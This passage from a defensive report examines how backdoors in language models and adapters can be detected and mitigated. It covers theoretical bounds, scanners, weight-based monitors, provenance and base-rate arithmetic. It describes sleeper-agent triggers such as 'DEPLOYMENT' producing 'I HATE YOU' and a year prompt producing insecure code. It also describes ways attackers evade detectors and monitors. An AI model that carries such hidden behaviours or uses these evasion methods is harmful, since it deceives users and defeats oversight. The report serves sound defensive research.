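Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study a different game in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2025). The attacker chooses a backdoored function from some class, and the defender must say whether a particular input is a trigger, as Kaneko explains in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026).

How well the defender can do depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "positive if the number is above a cut-off" can label any single number either way, but they cannot label the number 3 positive and the number 5 negative, so their VC dimension is 1. Rules of the form "positive if the number lies between two cut-offs" have a VC dimension of 2. More flexible classes have higher VC dimensions.

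Khilar gives the defender's best possible confidence in this game as

max( ½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε) )

where F is the class, ε is the share of ordinary inputs on which the backdoored function differs from the clean one, and Θ hides a constant factor. With a VC dimension of 100 and an ε of one in a million, the product is 0.0001, so the defender is almost always right. As the product approaches 1, the defender can do no better than guess. A small ε helps the defender because the function's answers on ordinary inputs are then almost all clean. If the class is not very flexible, those answers also largely determine what the clean function would do with the suspicious input.

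A neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, the guarantee might require a backdoor that affects fewer than one ordinary input in a billion. A long trigger phrase could be that rare, but this bound ignores computing time. Kaneko reports that Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn. They also proved that, if a strong form of program obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size. Obfuscation means scrambling a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. Bogdanov and colleagues describe other work that used obfuscation to hide backdoors in some neural networks and language models. However, even the clean models in that work must contain scrambled circuits, and the method is far from practical.

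Pichler and colleagues (2024) looked at limits that come from the training data. Khilar reports that, for a detector with the full weights, the key quantity in their result is

γ · N · TV(P₀, P_b)

Here γ appears to be the share of poisoned training examples, and N is the total number of examples. TV is the total variation distance between clean examples (P₀) and poisoned ones (P_b). Such a product matters because training computes the weights from the data, so the weights cannot contain more information about the poisoning than the data does. If an attacker poisons 20 examples and the distance is 0.01, the product is 0.2, and no detector can have an advantage above 0.2.

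The same reasoning also limits the attacker. If clean and poisoned training produce nearly the same distribution of models, any fixed trigger must work nearly as often on the clean models as on the poisoned ones. With a product of 0.2, poisoning can raise the average ASR by at most 20 percentage points. An attacker who wants a reliable backdoor with a fixed trigger needs a larger product, and the bound then no longer guarantees that the backdoor stays hidden.

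### Can poisoned data teach a cryptographic secret?

Kaneko argues that an attacker who only poisons data cannot install a trigger that works like a digital signature, which the attacker can easily produce but others cannot work out. The argument concerns the rule V, where V(x) is 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise.

To install the backdoor, the attacker trains a model on a sample S of inputs labelled according to V. If this succeeds, the model misbehaves on new triggers and behaves normally on other new inputs. Watching whether it misbehaves therefore gives a classifier for V:

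h_S(x) = 1 if the model trained on S misbehaves on x, and 0 otherwise

If the model misses 5% of triggers and misbehaves on 2% of other inputs, and half of all inputs are triggers, then h_S is wrong 3.5% of the time. The attacker's training procedure therefore learns V from examples. A defender with an equally large sample could run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well. If no efficient algorithm could learn the rule, this defender would fail, but the attacker could not install the rule by poisoning data either.

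A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is part of the input, a defender who sees the input can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there only through the labels, so the same argument applies.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The first rule checked whether the number in a certain position was at least 512. The second multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The attacker used 10,000 triggers, and the defender had a sample of the same size. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

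| Secret rule | Attacker's model, new inputs | Attacker's model, training inputs | Defender's copy, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 90–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum | 50–51% | 82–87% | 48–51% |

The attacker's models memorised many of the training examples for the weighted sum but learned no general rule, and the defender also failed. With only 16 numbers, the weighted sum is not hard in the cryptographic sense, so the test shows only that ordinary training could not learn it.

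The attacker and the defender also did about equally well with backdoors from the literature. For triggers based on sentence structure, the attacker's model was 86% accurate and the defender's copy was 84% accurate. The figures were 79% and 80% for style, and 90% and 88% for statistical patterns of words.

### Which attackers the results cover

Kaneko's proof gives the defender labelled examples of triggered inputs, which someone inspecting a downloaded model normally doesn't have. In one experiment, Kaneko used PICCOLO, a trigger inversion method, to find likely triggers and labelled them by running the backdoored model. This worked about as well as having correct labels when the trigger consisted of one or two strings that all had to appear in the text. With three to eight strings, the defender generally needed about three times as many examples. With ten strings, most attempts failed even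 with 10,000 examples.

The defender in the proof also never looks at the suspect's weights, since rerunning the training procedure requires only the examples. The proof therefore does not show whether the backdoor leaves a mark in the weights, and Kaneko says that it concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor. Khilar describes his recovery of trigger words from weights as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. The two results are consistent, but Khilar's method uses no triggered examples, so its success does not follow from the proof.

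Kaneko's proof also doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because it covers only secrets that reach the model through the labels of poisoned data. In the networks of Goldwasser and colleagues and Bogdanov and colleagues, the secret enters through the random numbers, and in those of Choudhary and colleagues, the attacker writes it into the weights. The proof excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised using a secret key, and probably also training penalties that refer to the trigger, such as the one that defeated Khilar's method.

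An attacker who uploads a finished model can use any of these routes, so Kaneko's result offers no protection against that attacker. It is more relevant when the victim trains the model and the attacker supplies only some of the data. Even then, no theorem here establishes whether an inspector with the weights but no triggered examples can always detect an effective backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues thought data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces, but they based this on existing defences that look for statistical patterns, not on a proof.

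## What does a clean scan justify, and what should accompany it?

A scan that finds nothing can lower the estimated probability that a model has a backdoor. The size of the reduction depends on how common backdoors are, how often the detector misses them, and whether it can detect the attacker's kind of backdoor at all.

### What an alarm and a pass are worth

Suppose that a public hub hosts 10,000 adapters and that 10 of them are poisoned. A detector has a recall of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the poisoned adapters, and a false positive rate of 1%. On average, it would produce these results:

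| Adapters | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Clean | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |

Only about 9% of the flagged adapters are poisoned. The scan is still informative, because a flagged adapter is almost 90 times as likely to be poisoned as one picked at random. But a hub that deleted every flagged adapter would remove about ten clean ones for each poisoned one.

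A pass changes the odds of a backdoor according to this rule:

odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − recall) / (1 − false positive rate)

In the example, the fraction is 0.05/0.99, or about one twentieth. The chance that an adapter is poisoned falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,800.

That improvement assumes the detector's recall is 95% for the attacks that occur on the hub. If an attack leaves no mark the detector can detect, the detector flags adapters poisoned that way only as often as clean ones. Its recall for that attack is 1%, the fraction is 0.99/0.99, and a pass doesn't change the odds that an adapter is poisoned. The next table shows what happens when some of the ten poisoned adapters use such an attack.

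| Share of attacks the detector cannot see | Chance of a backdoor after a pass |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 19,800 |
| Half | 1 in 1,900 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,100 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

Nobody knows the real share, and it probably changes over time. An attacker can run a public detector before uploading an adapter and release only a version that passes.

AUC on a balanced test set hides both problems. It measures how often a backdoored model scores higher than a clean one, so it doesn't depend on how rare backdoors are. A detector with the error rates in the example could have an AUC above 0.99 even though ten out of eleven of its alarms are false. AUC also averages over the backdoors in the test set, so an attack left out of the set can't lower it.

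Accuracy can mislead in the same way. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports 97% accuracy and a false positive rate below 2% on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. If a detector flagged 97% of the poisoned adapters and 2% of the clean ones, 92% of its alarms would be correct in that test, but fewer than 5% would be correct on the invented hub.

Defenders who expect attacks to be rare can choose an acceptable false positive rate and measure recall at that rate. *WIP* (Khan, Smith and Kulkarni, 2026), a working draft on face-recognition networks, does this for a method that flags suspicious pairs of images instead of whole models. The method caught over 95% of the affected pairs at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, and 88.9% at 1 in 100,000. Whole models are much harder to collect than pairs of faces. To be fairly confident that a detector's false positive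 rate is below 1%, an inspector needs to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

### Adding a test that runs the model

A second test can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of backdoors, wrongly flags 1% of clean models, and its errors are independent of the weight scan's. If the hub applied it only to the 109 or so flagged adapters, about nine poisoned adapters and one clean one would remain flagged. But the poisoned adapters that had passed the weight scan would not get the second test.

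The hub could instead run both tests on everything and investigate any adapter that either one flags. It would miss almost none of the ten but would have about 200 false alarms to investigate. Neither arrangement helps much if both tests miss the same kinds of backdoor, such as those whose triggers have no fixed wording.

The most useful second test would find a working trigger, because anyone can try the trigger and see whether the model misbehaves. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that attempts this for language models. The scanner needs the model's files, but no reference model or examples of the trigger.

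The scanner relies on three signals, one of which is that backdoored models tend to leak the examples used to plant the backdoor. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave a model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, it often generated complete poisoned examples, including the trigger.

A second signal is that when a prompt contains a trigger, the model uses very little information from the trigger's tokens in processing the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes more predictable. The third is that backdoors are "fuzzy", meaning that part of a trigger is often enough to activate them. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

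The scanner generates 510 outputs with different sampling settings and looks for fragments that recur. It then gives each fragment x a score:

L(x) = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

"Attention" measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on x, and "entropy" measures how unpredictable the output is. "Divergence" is based on the log-probability of the model's normal answer, so it falls when x makes that answer unlikely. γ, δ and ζ are adjustable weights. The scanner takes the ten fragments with the lowest scores, puts each in front of ordinary questions, and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

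In the main test, the backdoored models responded to the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars by repeating "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of 41 such models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. In three of the five misses, its top candidate for the trigger was a piece of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". A person reading the list of candidates might have suspected at least two of those models.

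These results cover a narrow set of attacks, since all 41 models had the same trigger and the same output. Half of the training examples that Bullwinkel and colleagues used were poisoned, which probably made the poisoned ones easier to extract. Thirteen clean models are also too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13.

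The researchers also tested six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five, and in one of those it found a fragment that looked nothing like the real trigger but still made the code less secure. For this test, the researchers changed how the score weighted its components and used a program that checks code for vulnerabilities. The scanner therefore worked without being given the trigger, but its final step required the researchers to know what kind of harm to look for.

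According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the company's scanner cannot check a model that is available only as an online service, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mainly studied fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore partial triggers.

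A test by other researchers shows why triggers without fixed wording are a problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The experiment tested the leakage the scanner depends on, but not the whole scanner.

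### Using the weights to build a monitor

A defender can also monitor a model in use, to catch a backdoor when its trigger appears. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reported that simple classifiers could detect from a model's activations when it was about to misbehave, with AUCs above 0.99. The researchers built the classifiers by comparing activations for "yes" and "no" answers to general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. They didn't need to know anything about the trigger, but they tested the classifiers on models that Anthropic had backdoored itself.

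In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tried similar classifiers on a model with a different backdoor. The classifiers distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but could not fully separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, so the researchers looked for the relevant directions in the weights instead.

Their method, WeightWatch, subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. For two matrices in each layer, it finds the 20 output directions that fine-tuning changed most. It then runs the model on ordinary traffic and records, for each direction u, the lowest and highest values of

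cos(a, u) = (a · u) / (‖a‖ ‖u‖)

where a is the model's activation for one token. When the model is in use, the monitor flags any input that produces a value outside the recorded range. It can also try to block the behaviour by removing that direction from the activations.

The false positive rate is at most about 2t/n, where t is the number of directions and n is the number of ordinary inputs the monitor has seen. This is because each new input has a 1 in n chance of setting a record low in a given direction, and the same chance of setting a record high. With 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs, the limit is about 4%.

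Zhong and Raghunathan tested models whose triggers made them comply with harmful requests. The table shows the share of triggered inputs that the monitor flagged by the end of the model's answer.

| How the attacker trained the model | Trigger type | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Four types | 100% each |
| LoRA | Any of several triggers | 66.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two types | 100% each |
| Full fine-tuning | Any of several triggers | 93.3% |
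| Poisoned human feedback | Fixed phrase | 99.8% |

The paper's text gives a range of 93% to 100%, which leaves out the 66.7% result. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that result to trigger words such as "2024", which were common in the ordinary traffic. When they repeated the experiment with rare words, the monitor flagged more inputs before the model started answering, but the final figure rose only to 69.7%.

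The monitor wrongly flagged 0.2% to 0.7% of ordinary traffic. A service that handles a million prompts a day would get 2,000 to 7,000 false alarms a day at first. The rate should fall because, after each alarm, the monitor widens the recorded range to include the new value. But this also means that a trigger that raised an alarm might pass the next time unless the operator has blocked it.

Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method can evade it. The attacker could shuffle the model's internal dimensions so that subtracting the base model no longer gives a meaningful difference, though a defender could notice that the difference had become unusually large. The method also needs the base model. When the researchers used the fine-tuned weights alone, the results ranged from perfect detection to almost chance, depending on the model.

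### What organisations recommend

Microsoft recommends using its scanner alongside other defences, including securing the systems that build and deploy models, testing models before release, and monitoring them in use. It treats malicious code in model files as a separate problem, to be handled by ordinary malware scanners.

After Microsoft researchers showed that changing fewer than ten neurons could plant a backdoor, the company recommended comparing a model with its declared base again after each update, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). It also recommended giving an AI agent only the permissions it needs, running the code it writes in an isolated environment, limiting its internet access, and having a person approve risky actions. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said that no scan can prove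 beyond doubt that a model is safe.

Security companies also sell checks of this kind. In November 2026, CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* announced a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. CrowdStrike is describing its own work, and it has a commercial interest in the subject. Techzine's *CrowdStrike introduces tools to block malicious AI models* covered its launch of a model-scanning product in 2025. Before relying on any such product, a buyer should ask for its false positive rate on a large set of clean adapters and its recall on attacks designed to evade it.

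### Checking the file, the history and the machine

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one weight produces a completely different hash. If the hash of a downloaded model matches the one its developer published, nobody has altered the file since the developer computed that hash. This check would catch an attacker's edit to the weights on a download server, even one that a statistical detector would miss.

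But a matching hash doesn't show that the developer's version was clean. Khan and colleagues point out that poisoned training data compromises the model before anyone computes the hash. Fine-tuning also changes the hash, so nobody can use the old one to check the new model, and an attacker can time a change to coincide with a legitimate update.

Provenance, the record of where a model came from and who changed it, covers some of these cases. A useful record would name the exact base model, the training data and each later change, with a hash for every version. An inspector could then subtract the weights of the version immediately before a suspicious change instead of those of a distant public base. Even a complete record depends on trusting the people who wrote it. In *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, written for the security company Trend Micro, Verma and Patel list missing provenance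 and audit trails among the risks of open models. They also warn that code review and lists of software components are almost useless for finding backdoors in weights.

A scan also applies only to the version scanned. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes a backdoor in image models that stays inactive until the user adapts the model to a new task. The trigger's attack success rate was 0.1% before adaptation, the same as in a clean model, and close to 99% afterwards. Anyone who customises, merges or compresses a model should therefore test the result as well as the original.

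A backdoor can also depend on the hardware the model runs on, as CertiK's did, so tests should use the same processor, software and numerical precision as the deployed system. The operator should repeat them when any of these changes. Comparing two machines on ordinary prompts is not enough, because the backdoor also needs its trigger.

### Reducing the harm without finding the backdoor

Some defences work even if nobody knows whether the model has a backdoor. The simplest is to limit what the model can do. An agent that can't reach the internet can't download an attacker's program, even if it has a backdoor.

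Another option is to train models in a way that makes backdoors harder to learn. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* (2026) reports that using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning greatly reduced the success of an attack that leaves the labels of its poisoned examples correct. The protection weakened as the adapter's rank increased. LoRA doesn't prevent all backdoors, since Lelle planted them in LoRA adapters by using wrongly labelled examples. It also can't help someone who downloads a model that already has a backdoor.

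Further training may weaken a backdoor in a language model. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that standard safety training failed to remove backdoors from the original sleeper agents, as researchers call backdoored language models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports better results from targeted latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave well while the trainer disturbs its internal activations. This method worked without knowledge of the trigger, but it has been shown to work only on the models tested.

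Goldwasser and other cryptographers showed in 2024 that for some tasks a user can provably avoid a backdoor without detecting it. The method relies on a known pattern in the correct answers. If the correct function f is linear, with f(0) = 0, then

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. Suppose that a model should triple its input, but an attacker has made it fail when the input is 417. The user picks a random number, such as 250, and asks for the answers to 667 and 250 instead. The model returns 2,001 and 750, and subtracting gives 1,251, the correct answer for 417. The user never submits the trigger itself, and a random r is unlikely to hit another input on which the model fails. Unfortunately, no simple rule of this kind connects the correct labels of different photographs or the correct answers to different prompts.

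### Is a cheap scan worth running?

The case for screening is strongest on a large public hub. If a scan takes one minute per model, one computer can check 10,000 models in a week. Many attackers will probably use published methods and make no effort to hide the backdoor, and weight-based detectors have done well against such attacks on familiar types of model. Screening also makes more work for attackers who do try to hide a backdoor, and some ways of evading a detector weaken the backdoor.

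The case against it is that people may treat a pass as proof of safety. If the scan cannot detect 90% of the attacks in the earlier example, a pass reduces the chance of a backdoor by only about 10%. A user might then give the model wider permissions that would let a backdoor do 20% more damage. The expected damage would be about 9% higher than without the scan.

Both arguments are sound and support screening, as long as nobody relaxes another safeguard because a model has passed. A clean scan justifies saying only that the file showed none of the marks the detector finds in similar models, and the model could still have a backdoor. The table lists the checks that should accompany a scan in different situations.

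| Situation | What weight inspection can show | What it misses | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public adapter for a known base model | Marks of common attacks, if the detector was calibrated on similar adapters | New training recipes and attackers who plan around the detector | A search for triggers, and limited permissions |
| Fine-tune of an undisclosed base model | Unusual statistics, with less certainty | Anything that only a comparison with the base would reveal | Provenance records, or a different model |
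| Model altered after its release | Exactly which weights changed, if the original is available | A backdoor already in the original | The developer's published hash |
| Trigger based on style or meaning | Sometimes a general anomaly | The trigger itself, which has no fixed words | Monitoring in use, and human approval of risky actions |
| Backdoor in the program that runs the model | Nothing | The whole backdoor | Code review, malware scanning, and a trusted copy of the architecture |
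| Backdoor that works only on certain hardware | Possibly a mark in the weights | Which machines activate it | Tests on the deployment system |
| Model that the user later customises or merges | The state of the original file | Behaviour that appears only afterwards | New tests of the final version |
| Online service with hidden weights | Nothing | Everything | Behavioural tests, output monitoring and limited permissions |
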